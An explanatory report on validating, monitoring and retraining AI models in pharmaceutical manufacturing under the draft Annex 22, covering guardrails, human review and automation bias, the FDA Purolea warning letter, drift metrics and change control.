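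The three exclusions therefore need to be judged separately. The ban on probabilistic output is the weakest, since a company can measure how much the output varies. For generative models, the case for exclusion depends largely on the form of the output. A company can write acceptance criteria for a choice among three departments, but it would struggle to do so for a free-text investigation report, which may have hundreds of acceptable versions and can be wrong in countless ways.

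### The EMA workshop

EMA held its workshop to help the drafters decide whether to judge models by their impact rather than their determinism. The first day, 30 June 2026, was open, and EMA planned to broadcast it. On 1 July, the drafting group reviewed the experts' contributions in private.

According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), industry and professional associations were to lead all six workshop topics. EFPIA, which represents drug companies in Europe, had three, including the regulatory route for probabilistic models and human oversight. The Parenteral Drug Association had technical reliability and cybersecurity, and ISPE had validation. EMA also invited academics and regulators and asked the speakers to report disagreements among the experts. Even so, organizations whose members want to use these models were to present the evidence on whether the models are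 safe enough.

EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report. In August, Drapeau described the report as still expected and took the workshop as a sign that regulators were reconsidering the exclusion, although EMA had not said so.

Many of EMA's questions were about guardrails, which are checks around a model meant to block or contain bad output. EMA asked how reliably they can prevent, detect or contain invented facts and wrong recommendations, what evidence would justify relying on them, and what should happen when they fail. It also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits however many guardrails and human checks a company adds.

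### What a guardrail can do

The simplest guardrails restrict the output. The company's software could accept only "equipment", "sterility" or "records" from the routing model and send anything else to a person. This prevents routing to a department that doesn't exist, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

Other guardrails compare the output with a trusted source. If a language model drafts a sterilization procedure, an ordinary program can check every temperature in the draft against the approved process settings. It would catch 112 °C every time, and the company could validate it like the fill-height check, but it would not detect a missing step.

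*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) describes guardrails of this kind that Hakim, Painter and colleagues built for a model that turned reports of drug side effects into readable text. One looked for wrong drug names and side effect terms. Another detected unusual documents before the model processed them, and another marked passages the model was uncertain about. The system was a proof of concept, and the paper presents the guardrails as a defence against only certain types of error.

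A company can also have a second language model review the first one's output. This can catch errors that nobody can express as a rule, but the second model's judgments may be inconsistent, like those of the scoring model in *ListQA*. It may also be prone to the same errors as the first model and so fail to catch them.

The error rates of guardrails also need to be measured. If the routing tool gets 2% of 10,000 reports wrong, and a guardrail stops 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the guardrail stops 180 wrong answers and 490 right ones, and misses 20 wrong answers.

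| | Guardrail stops | Guardrail passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong answers | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 right answers | 490 | 9,310 |

The error rate among all reports falls from 2% to 0.2%, and staff have to review 670 reports. The company also needs evidence that the guardrail stops at least 90% of errors. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need 29 genuine errors, all of them stopped, which would mean checking about 1,450 outputs at a 2% error rate. Showing that the guardrail stops at least 99% would take 299 errors, all stopped, and about 15,000 outputs. Staff could plant errors to speed this up, but planted errors, like artificial cracks, may be easier to catch than real ones.

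To answer EMA's question about escalation, the vial company should send a report to a person whenever a guardrail blocks an answer or fails, and should not release the batch until that person has dealt with it. Drapeau describes a case from April 2026 that lacked such a hold. FDA sent a drug maker a warning letter because its quality unit had not adequately reviewed AI-generated specifications and master production records before they went into use.

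The company can also limit the harm a wrong answer can do. Staff could read every deviation report as they do now, and the language model could be allowed to add a sterility review but not cancel one. If the model reported a problem that didn't exist, a specialist would spend some time on an unnecessary review. If it missed a real problem, staff could still catch it, as they would without the model. This protection depends on staff reading the reports as carefully as they did before.

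## Making human review of model output count as a control

Suppose the vial company uses a static model to grade deviation reports, and a specialist approves or changes each grade. Because the specialist will catch some of the model's mistakes, the company may test the model less under the draft Annex 22, but it must then document and monitor the specialist's part in the process.

### What the company owes in exchange

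Clause 3.3 of the draft covers human-in-the-loop arrangements, in which a person makes the decision using the model's output as one input. If "the effort to test such model has been diminished", PIC/S wants the intended use to state the operator's responsibility. The company must also monitor the operator's training and performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 also calls for records of the reviews. Depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested, staff may have to review or test every output under a written procedure.

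The draft gives no examples, so the right-hand column is illustrative.

| Duty | Version for the deviation model |
|---|---|
| Write down the responsibility | The specialist reads the whole report, compares the grade with the grading procedure, and answers for the final grade. |
| Train the reviewer | Before approving live reports, the specialist grades 50 past ones, including some that the model got wrong. |
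| Record each review | The system logs the model version, proposed grade, final grade, reviewer, time, and reason for any change. |
| Measure performance | The company tracks how many planted errors the specialist catches and how often a second specialist disagrees. |

The first row belongs to the description of the intended use, so the company must settle it before acceptance testing.

Sachin Bhandari, a consultant who wrote about the draft in Pharmaceutical Online, calls this arrangement a trade. In his experience, showing that a person reviews consistently is harder than testing software, because most teams have had far less practice at it.

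PIC/S does not specify how much testing human review can replace or how good the reviewer must be. Read literally, clause 3.3 also requires nothing of the reviewer if the company tests the model in full, even if the company still relies on the reviewer to catch errors. EMA asked the experts at its 2026 workshop how much human oversight is still needed when a model has guardrails, and whether that oversight is sufficient.

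### A fault that showed only in the trend

A human reviewed every output of the deviation tool that was trained on data from a sterile site and graded a packaging site's reports too low. According to Bhandari, the tool used the incident description and the reporter's answers to a few questions from the tool to propose a risk grade and text for the corrective and preventive action. The quality team found each grade plausible and approved it.

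Bhandari and the client found the fault only in a periodic review, when they compared a few months of grades by site and saw that the packaging site had no high grades. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, and it doesn't include the number of reports or wrong grades. But arithmetic shows why reviewers could miss such a fault. If one deviation in ten deserves a high grade, a run of five reports without one wouldn't look unusual, because it happens 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A run of 29 happens less than 5% of the time. At ten reports a month, the pattern would take about three months to stand out, and only someone looking at all of the site's grades together would notice it. Even then, a packaging site may simply have fewer serious deviations, so the next step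 would be to regrade a sample of its reports.

A separate acceptance test on the packaging site's reports could have revealed the fault before anyone used the tool there. A company that relies on human review to reduce testing might well skip that test.

### How often people notice a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest estimate of the size of this bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

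| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use a real tool. The figures may also not apply to deviation reports. Still, a drug maker should not assume that a senior specialist is immune.

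Wrong advice may mislead reviewers even when they don't think it came from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate under either label. A second human reviewer who can see the first one's answer may therefore be a weaker check than it seems.

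*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a much smaller effect in an experiment with the general public and cadets at the US Military Academy. Participants made an identification before they saw the AI's advice. The rate of abandoning their own answer to follow wrong advice was 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, although the task also differed from reading mammograms. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the AI did not flag it.

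The effort a correction takes also affects whether reviewers make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. If the specialist at the vial company can approve a grade with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it, the software encourages approval.

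Document review is closer to the specialist's job, and people are poor at it even without a machine's suggestion. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes controlled trials in which researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into scientific manuscripts. Peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of these flaws, and training helped little.

AI can also help reviewers work faster and more accurately. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to the lawsuit. With an assistant that cited its sources, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed. This is good evidence for giving reviewers such a tool, but a company that wants to count the reviewer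 as a control also needs to know how often reviewers accept the tool's mistakes, which an average gain does not show.

Telling reviewers about a model's errors seems to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with a biased AI, and concludes that warnings reduced how much of its bias they adopted. The warning should also be accurate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewer was a language model checking briefs that contained planted errors. When the researcher told it that 3% of the briefs were wrong, although 30% actually were, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it had the true rate, it always looked something up and no wrong figure got through. People may behave differently, but the vial company can easily give its specialist the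 error rate from the acceptance test, broken down by site and type of deviation.

### A reviewer who misses 30% of planted errors

The company can measure the specialist's performance by planting errors. In this illustrative example, the model grades 2,000 reports a year and grades 100 of them (5%) too low. Over the year, the quality unit adds 40 invented reports whose proposed grades are too low. The specialist knows that some reports are invented but not which ones, and approves 12 of the 40, a miss rate of 30%.

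If the specialist misses real errors as often as planted ones, 30 of the model's 100 low grades will stand each year, for a final error rate of 5% × 30% = 1.5%. But 40 planted errors is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 17% to 47%, so between about 17 and 47 low grades could stand each year.

The same figures show how much testing the specialist can replace. Suppose the company wants no more than 1% of reports to have too low a grade after review:

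- Without counting the review, the model would have to grade 299 test reports without an error of this kind.
- If the specialist certainly caught 70% of errors, the model could be wrong on one report in 30, and 89 test reports would be enough.
- The 40 planted errors show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is no higher than about 44%. The model could then be wrong on about 2.3% of reports, which takes about 130 test reports to show.

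The exchange saves roughly 170 test reports but requires 40 planted ones. The conclusion is also slightly weaker because it depends on two 95% limits holding at once. The "no decrease" clause also applies to models with a human reviewer, so the company could accept a 2.3% error rate only if its specialists' error rate when grading alone was at least that high.

The model in the example would almost certainly fail even the easier tests, because it is wrong 5% of the time. To keep the model, the company would need a specialist who misses no more than 20% of errors. To show this, the specialist would have to miss no more than three of 40 planted errors.

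If most of the 12 misses came from one site, the specialist may need training on that site's process. If they are spread evenly across sites, the company could ask the specialist to grade each report before seeing the model's grade, although this would lose much of the time the model saves. Either way, the company has to plant new errors to find out whether the change worked.

A second specialist would also help, but the two are likely to miss some of the same misleading reports. Language models used as reviewers also share errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which nine model judges made the same errors so often that their combined votes provided about as much information as two independent votes.

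### Checks that use real errors

*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can overstate the share of real errors a reviewer catches. People can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and nobody had thought of the packaging site's fault. People also tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. If a new version of the model made only ten errors a year, the specialist might catch a smaller share of them, and a large number of planted errors would hide this by making errors seem common.

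The company must also keep planted errors out of real decisions. The software can stop an invented report from starting an investigation. On a line where people inspect vials, staff would have to put an invisible mark on each planted defective vial and account for all of them before releasing the batch.

A blind second review uses real reports instead. Another specialist grades a random sample without seeing the model's grade or the first specialist's decision, and an expert settles any disagreement. If the first review misses 30 low grades a year, a sample of 400 of the 2,000 reports would contain about six. That result would be consistent with anything from about 11 to 65 a year, so the method gives only a rough estimate. It can, however, find kinds of error that nobody planned for. The sample should include enough reports from every site, because a small site might contribute only a handful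 to a plain random sample.

Blind reviews can also show when the company can safely stop reviewing. *Counting the Bandages* suggests stopping after about 3/q audits without an error, where q is the highest error rate at which skipping review is acceptable. If q is 1%, that is 300 audits, close to the 299 from the sample size formula. The audits have to come from the same kind of task, so 300 clean reports from the sterile site would not justify dropping review at the packaging site.

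The override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes, is the easiest measure to collect because the system already logs it. In the example, the specialist corrects 70 of 2,000 grades, or 3.5%. If the rate fell to 0.5%, the model might have improved, or the specialist might have stopped reading. The override rate alone can't show which happened, but planting a few errors and checking whether the specialist corrects them would.

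Overrides can also be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. In a small experiment it mentions, 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. That comparison required a record of their first decisions, so the specialist at the vial company would have to enter a grade before seeing the model's, at least for a sample of reports.

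### The Purolea warning letter

On 2 April 2026, FDA sent Purolea Cosmetics Lab a warning letter about unreviewed AI-generated documents (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products for shingles and genital herpes. Investigators had inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025.

Most of the letter concerns problems unrelated to AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The company released products without testing them for microbes and did not properly test its ingredients. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also considered the shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs.

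One part is headed "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing". The owner had told the investigators that the company used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. FDA cited the company under 21 CFR 211.22(c) for failing to review these documents. That rule makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

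The company had also distributed its drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process consistently yields a product of the right quality. When investigators raised this, the owner said the company had not known of the requirement because the AI agent's output had not included it. FDA called this overreliance on AI. Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for such work, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and clear any output.

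The letter is not a precedent for validating a model, because Purolea used AI to write documents, not to inspect product or control equipment, and FDA did not discuss test data, acceptance criteria or error rates. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), did not think the agency objected to drafting with AI. Richardson thought the problem was that nobody had reviewed the documents and nobody at the company knew enough to recognize what was wrong.

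In the ISPE blog post *What You're Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, Hubmayr attributes the case to automation bias, in which reviewers relax because a text looks complete. That explanation fits the owner's trust in the AI agent, but the letter describes no reviewer who looked at a document and missed an error. The missing process validation is the more useful warning, because a specialist could have checked every sentence the AI wrote without noticing that a whole activity was absent. To catch such an omission, the reviewer has to start from a list of what the rules require and look for each item.

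BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) points out that FDA needed no new rule on AI to make its finding. The article recommends collecting the approved source documents before the AI drafts anything, so that a reviewer can check the draft against them. The company should then keep those sources, the reviewer's main checks, the changes made before approval, and the quality unit's clearance, but it need not keep every prompt.

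Purolea's warning letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that the earlier letters were about whether an AI product was itself a medical device that FDA regulates. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), a vendor's keyword search of warning letters and inspection reports up to April, found five documents that mentioned AI. In each, AI was one of eight or nine observations, alongside more serious and familiar violations. As of early December 2026, FDA does not appear to have issued a second letter about the misuse of AI in drug manufacturing.

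## Monitoring the model and controlling retraining and supplier updates

The vial company's acceptance test result applies to one version of the model, on one line, with glass from one supplier. In clauses 10.1 to 10.4 of the draft Annex 22, PIC/S says that to keep this result valid after release, the company must control changes, guard the approved configuration, and monitor the model's performance and inputs.

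### Which changes call for a retest

Under clause 10.1, the company must place the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before using the model. It must then document any change to these and evaluate whether to retest the model. A decision not to retest must be "fully justified". The clause also covers changes to the physical objects that the model takes as input, so a new glass supplier counts as a change even if the software stays the same.

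These decisions are illustrative:

| Change | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Greener vials from a new supplier | Retest, and perhaps retrain | The intended use names glass supplier A |
| Stoppers in a different colour | Retest on rubber fragments | Good vials look almost the same, but fragments of the new rubber do not |
| Security patch on the inspection computer | Rerun stored photographs, and retest only if a score changes | The output is deterministic |
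| New outer carton | No retest | The camera never sees the carton |

Rerunning stored photographs would be useless for a new lamp, because staff took them under the old one.

Clause 10.2 requires measures to detect unauthorized changes. The computer could calculate the hash of the parameter file before each batch and block the start if the hash differs from the approved one. The check should also cover the settings, because an operator who wanted fewer rejects could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing the hash of the parameter file. No one who can change the parameters or settings should be able to edit the list of approved hashes.

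### What 50 known defects can reveal

Clause 10.3 of the draft calls for regular monitoring of the model's performance, measured with its own metrics, to detect changes such as a change in lighting. In production, however, nobody knows the true condition of most vials. Staff can examine the rejects and count how many were good, but a cracked vial that the model accepts leaves the line unnoticed.

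The reject rate is easy to track but is a poor measure of missed defects. Suppose the model finds 99% of the 200 defective vials in a batch and wrongly rejects 1% of the 19,800 good ones. It would reject about 396 vials, and that number would vary by about 20 from batch to batch by chance. If detection fell to 97%, the total would drop by only four. The reject rate is more useful for detecting a rise in false rejects, because an increase from 1% to 1.5% would add 99 vials.

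To monitor detection, the company could run 50 known defective vials past the camera before each batch. If a single miss triggered an alarm, a healthy model that detects 99% of such vials would cause a false alarm before about 39% of batches (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If detection fell to 97%, tripling the miss rate, there would still be no alarm before about 22% of batches (0.97⁵⁰).

Requiring more misses reduces the false alarms but also makes the check less sensitive. Combining the results of ten batches works much better:

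| Alarm rule | Healthy model (99%) sets it off | Degraded model (97%) sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 miss in 50 | 39% | 78% |
| At least 2 misses in 50 | 9% | 44% |
| At least 3 misses in 50 | 1.4% | 19% |
| At least 11 misses in 500 | 1.3% | 89% |

The drawback is a delay of ten batches. With ten cracked vials per batch, a model that detects 97% of them would let about three through in that time, compared with one for a model working normally. The company can use both rules because they catch different problems. If the lamp failed and detection dropped to 60%, the model would miss about 20 of the 50 vials, and the company would know before the batch started.

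These figures are based on 50 new defective vials each time, but in practice the company would reuse the same kit. That makes a change easier to detect, because each vial's results can be compared with its earlier ones. If the model has caught vial 17 in 200 runs and now misses it twice in a row, something has probably happened to the camera, the lamp or the vial. But testing with the same kit will not show that a worn gripper has started making a new kind of crack.

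Comparisons of this kind need a baseline from a time when the system was known to be working. In *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, a Pharmaceutical Online article about AI systems with variable output, consultant Kayla Britt takes this idea from Walter Shewhart, who developed statistical control charts for factories. She argues that without the baseline rate of each type of failure, investigators cannot tell ordinary variation from a defect that someone could find and correct.

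### Measuring drift

Clause 10.4 requires the company to check regularly that its inputs are still within the input sample space, and to define metrics for drift. The draft names none. A common choice is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether new loan applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a credit score. It compares the share of cases in each of several bands:

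PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of reference cases in band i, and aᵢ is the share of recent cases in that band. Each term is zero if the two shares are equal and positive otherwise.

In this illustrative example, the company measures how green the glass looks in each photograph. It sets the bands so that each contains a quarter of the vials from the reference batches.

| Green tint | Reference batches | Latest batch | Contribution to PSI |
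|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Low | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| High | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |

The total is about 0.23. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this result would call for a closer look.

The rule of thumb is a poor guide for a production line, though. If nothing has changed, the PSI averages about (B − 1)(1/N + 1/M), where B is the number of bands and N and M are the numbers of cases in the two groups. With four bands and 20,000 vials in each group, that is 0.0003. A PSI of 0.05 would be far too large to be due to chance, although a lender might ignore it. The company should base its limit on how much the PSI has varied between past batches that caused no trouble.

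A high PSI means that the old test results may no longer apply, although the model may still handle greener glass perfectly well. A low PSI does not prove that the model is safe. If all ten cracked vials in a batch had a new kind of crack, they would be 0.05% of the photographs and would hardly change any index. If the company decided to treat smaller metal specks as defects, the correct labels would change but the photographs would not, and only newly labelled vials could reveal that kind of drift.

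Someone also has to respond when an index crosses its limit. Section 8 of the European Commission's draft Annex 11 requires companies to justify alarm limits and keep an alarm log that ordinary users cannot edit. Whoever acknowledges a critical alarm must add a comment explaining why. For the vial line, the procedure might be to hold the batch until people have inspected a sample of the accepted vials.

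### From trigger to rollback

The company should treat a retrained model as a new version with no test results of its own. The draft annex has no step-by-step procedure for this, but one follows from its clauses on change control and testing:

1. **Confirm the trigger.** The company writes down in advance what can start a retraining, such as a drift alarm or a new defect type. It then looks for a simpler cause, such as a dirty lens.
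2. **Open a change request.** This states what the new version should do better, what must not get worse, and which tests will decide.
3. **Approve the data.** Experts check the new labels, and the company records where each vial came from and confirms that no test vials are included.
4. **Train and freeze.** Developers choose a candidate with the validation set, then record its training run and hash.
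5. **Retest.** The candidate must meet the acceptance criteria for every subgroup, including the defects that the retraining was not about.
6. **Compare.** The old and new versions judge the same vials, and an expert examines every vial that only the old version got right.
7. **Run in the background.** The new version judges live photographs while the old one still controls the gate.
8. **Release.** The quality unit approves the change, and staff update the traceability matrix, the approved hash and the monitoring baselines.
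9. **Be ready to go back.** The company keeps the old version in working order and decides beforehand which results would make it return to that version.

Britt gives an example of why the first step matters. An AI agent reviewing batch records compared a result with a limit from an approved document for a different strength of the product, so it failed to report the result. Retraining the agent would not have corrected the choice of document. On the vial line, retraining on photographs taken through a dirty lens could teach the model to ignore smudges, and it might then ignore faint particles too.

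In the third step, if people examine only the vials that the model rejected, the new training set will contain none of the cracks that the model missed, and the next version may miss the same kinds. The company should therefore include cracked vials that inspectors found among the accepted ones or that customers returned.

The background run in step 7 takes little inspection time because people only need to check the vials on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 2,000 of 200,000 vials over ten batches, one inspector could check them all in about six hours at ten seconds each. Vials that only the new version rejected may have defects that the old version missed. But this check won't catch vials that both versions get wrong.

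A company cannot always go back to the previous version of the model. If it retrained because its glass had changed, the old version has no valid test results for the new glass, and the only safe fallback is manual inspection. The faulty version may also have accepted defective vials already. If the company has stored its photographs and can match each one to a batch, it can run them through another version and recall suspect vials from the warehouse.

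### Same accuracy, different mistakes

The comparison in step 6 is necessary because two versions with the same score can make different mistakes. Suppose each is 99% accurate on the same 10,000 vials, so each gets 100 wrong. If they get the same 100 wrong, nothing has changed. If their errors do not overlap at all, the result looks like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
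| Old version right | 9,800 | 100 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 0 |

The new version has corrected 100 mistakes and introduced 100 others, which in the worst case are much more dangerous. If 100 of the 10,000 vials are defective, the old version might have found all of them and wrongly rejected 100 good vials. A new version that accepted every vial would also be 99% accurate, but it would miss all 100 defective vials.

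A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues reduced negative flips in image classifiers with a training method that gives extra weight to examples the old model classified correctly. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues found negative flips across the tasks of a standard language benchmark. Neither study involved medicines, but the cause is general. Networks with almost the same score can disagree about many individual images, as the experiments with random seeds showed.

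An update can also harm a process in which people make the final decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate model can make the person and model perform worse together. People learn where a model tends to fail, and an update can make it fail in cases where they have learned to trust it. If the company updates the model that grades deviations, it should tell the specialist which kinds of report the new version handles differently, and plant new errors to check that the specialist still catches them.

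A company needs a rule for how many negative flips to tolerate. Banning them all would block nearly every update, since some borderline vials will change verdict by chance. Suppose that on 299 cracked vials the new version catches three that the old one missed but misses nine that the old one caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. That is weak evidence of a decline, but the company can examine the nine newly missed vials. If six of them have cracks in the base, it has found a problem that the percentages could not show. It would be reasonable to require an explanation for every negative flip on cracked vials, but only set a numerical limit for good vials with bubbles.

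### Using the same test vials again

Collecting 149 cracked vials takes 15 batches, so the company will be tempted to reuse them for each new version. Reusing them causes two problems.

The first is that repeated attempts give inadequate candidates more chances to pass. As before the first release, if each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate candidate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Successive versions of a model usually make many of the same mistakes, so the attempts are not independent and the real figure will often be lower, though still well above the 5% that the company thinks it has accepted.

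The other problem is that developers use the test results to decide what to change, even if no test vial enters the training set. If a candidate model misses three cracks near the neck and the developers add photographs of similar cracks to the training set, the next candidate may catch all three but be no better at detecting types of crack that the test set lacks.

The draft Annex 22 sets no limit on the reuse of test data. It also makes test data hard to keep from developers, because clause 7.3 requires an investigation of every failed test, and a useful investigation involves looking at the vials that the model missed. Once the developers have seen those vials, the company should move them to the training set and collect new ones for testing.

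There are several remedies, and a company can combine them:

- It can collect new test vials for every version. This is the best protection, but it limits how often the company can retrain.
- It can set a stricter test. To keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 5% over ten attempts, it could allow 0.5% for each. The number of cracked vials needed to show 98% detection with no misses then rises from 149 to 263. This works only if the developers learn nothing from each test except that the candidate failed.
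- It can keep two sets, one for routine comparisons between candidates and a sealed one for the final test.
- It can replace part of the set each time and report the results for the new vials separately.

The stricter test is also more likely to reject a good model. A version that truly detects 99.5% of cracks would have a 47% chance of passing with 149 vials but only a 27% chance with 263.

It is less clear how much harm reusing a test set does in practice. Researchers tested image classifiers on the same public benchmarks for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) describes new test sets for two of these benchmarks, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark and 11 to 14 on the other. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones,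 and the paper concludes that reuse was not the main cause of the drop, which probably occurred because the new images were slightly harder.

This is somewhat reassuring, but those benchmarks had thousands of test images, and a developer can adapt a model to 149 cracked vials much more easily. According to the study, a new test set can also be harder or easier than the old one even if people collect it in the same way, so a company that uses the first remedy should run both versions of its model on the new vials instead of comparing the new score with an old one.

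### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a medical device maker must generally make a new submission to FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For a model that improves with data, this could mean a submission for every retraining. A law from December 2022 lets FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new submission.

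FDA issued the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers labelling and the changes that still require a new submission. A plan has three parts, as in the December 2024 version. The middle column below follows the 2024 text, and the last column illustrates how the vial company could borrow the format.

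| Part | Contents | Adapted to the vial line |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A few specific changes that the maker can test, and how often it expects to make them | Retrain at most four times a year on new photographs of defects already in the intended use |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and updating the device | Fresh test vials, the original criteria, and the nine steps above |
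| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Learning new fibres might weaken crack detection, so every version repeats the crack test |

In the 2024 text, FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Comparing it with only the last version could miss a slow decline. If the company allowed the crack detection rate to fall by 0.5 percentage points with each version, ten updates could lower it from 99.5% to 94.5% without exceeding that limit.

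The plan must also state that if an evaluation fails, the manufacturer will record the failure and not implement the change. The manufacturer may repeat the evaluation only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is clearer than the draft Annex 22, which apparently lets a company justify a failure. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, and departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated".

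The vial company cannot apply for such a plan because its inspection model is production equipment, not a medical device. Even for products that combine a device with a drug, the guidance covers only the device part. FDA addresses the software that device makers use in production separately, in its software assurance guidance. Under that guidance, the maker of a device with premarket approval should submit a 30-day notice for a change to production software that could foreseeably compromise safety, and can report less serious changes in an annual report.

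Drug makers have a comparable tool, the post-approval change management protocol. ICH, the body through which medicines regulators and industry agree on technical requirements, describes it in its Q12 guideline, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019). The company first submits a description of a planned change, the studies it will do and the acceptance criteria. Once the regulator approves these, the company does the studies. If the results meet the criteria, it can make the change with a simpler submission than it would otherwise have needed. If they do not, it cannot use the protocol for that change. FDA calls such a document a comparability protocol.

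Whether the vial model needs a protocol depends on the medicine's marketing application. In Q12, "established conditions" are the details in an application that a company cannot change without telling the regulator. If the company states in the application only that it inspects every vial, retraining the model probably needs no submission. The company would manage the change within its own quality system, and inspectors would see the records on their next visit. If the application describes the model and its detection rate, a protocol could save months for each update.

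### Scheduled retraining and continuous learning

Scheduled retraining would fit all of these frameworks. A model that developers retrain every quarter, test and freeze again is still static under the draft Annex 22, and clause 10.1 allows the change. A plan approved in advance would set the criteria and the permitted changes before anyone favoured a particular candidate model, but it would not reduce the testing.

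The supply of cracked vials limits the vial company's retraining schedule more than the rules do. At one batch a day, collecting 149 fresh cracked vials for testing takes about three working weeks, and the developers need cracked vials for training as well. The company can therefore retrain quarterly, but not weekly, if it tests each new version on fresh vials. A fixed schedule is also a weak reason to retrain a working model, because retraining risks new mistakes for little benefit when monitoring shows no drift and no new defects have appeared. The company could schedule a review every quarter and retrain only if it finds a reason to.

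Continuous learning is different because the version in use changes too often to test. If the model adjusts its parameters after every batch, Monday's test results no longer describe the model in use on Tuesday. The company also loses the checks that depend on a fixed version. The hash changes every day, and if a kit result differs from last week's, the company can't tell whether the lamp or the learning caused the difference.

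FDA is more open to automatic updates than the drafters of Annex 22, who would exclude them from critical uses. In the 2024 text, the agency says it will consider plans for devices that update automatically, even continuously. It suggests that makers limit the range of automatic updates and recommends discussing such plans with the agency early. A limit might block any update that lowers detection on a stored test set, but the model would be tested on the same set hundreds of times, with all the problems of reusing test data.

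A company could get much of the benefit by letting a copy of the model learn in the background while a frozen version controls the gate. When the copy seems clearly better, developers freeze it and send it through the retraining procedure. The draft would allow this because the model making the decisions is static. The company would have to count every copy it tests as an attempt, even if it discards most of them.

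### When a supplier runs the model

Everything so far assumes that the company controls the parameter file. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers, it can change the model without the company's knowledge. Arif Azad, director of engineering validation at Pfizer, says that teams often underestimate model drift and supplier responsibilities. In an interview for Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*, Azad also says that before routine use of a model begins, a company should have a plan for retiring it.

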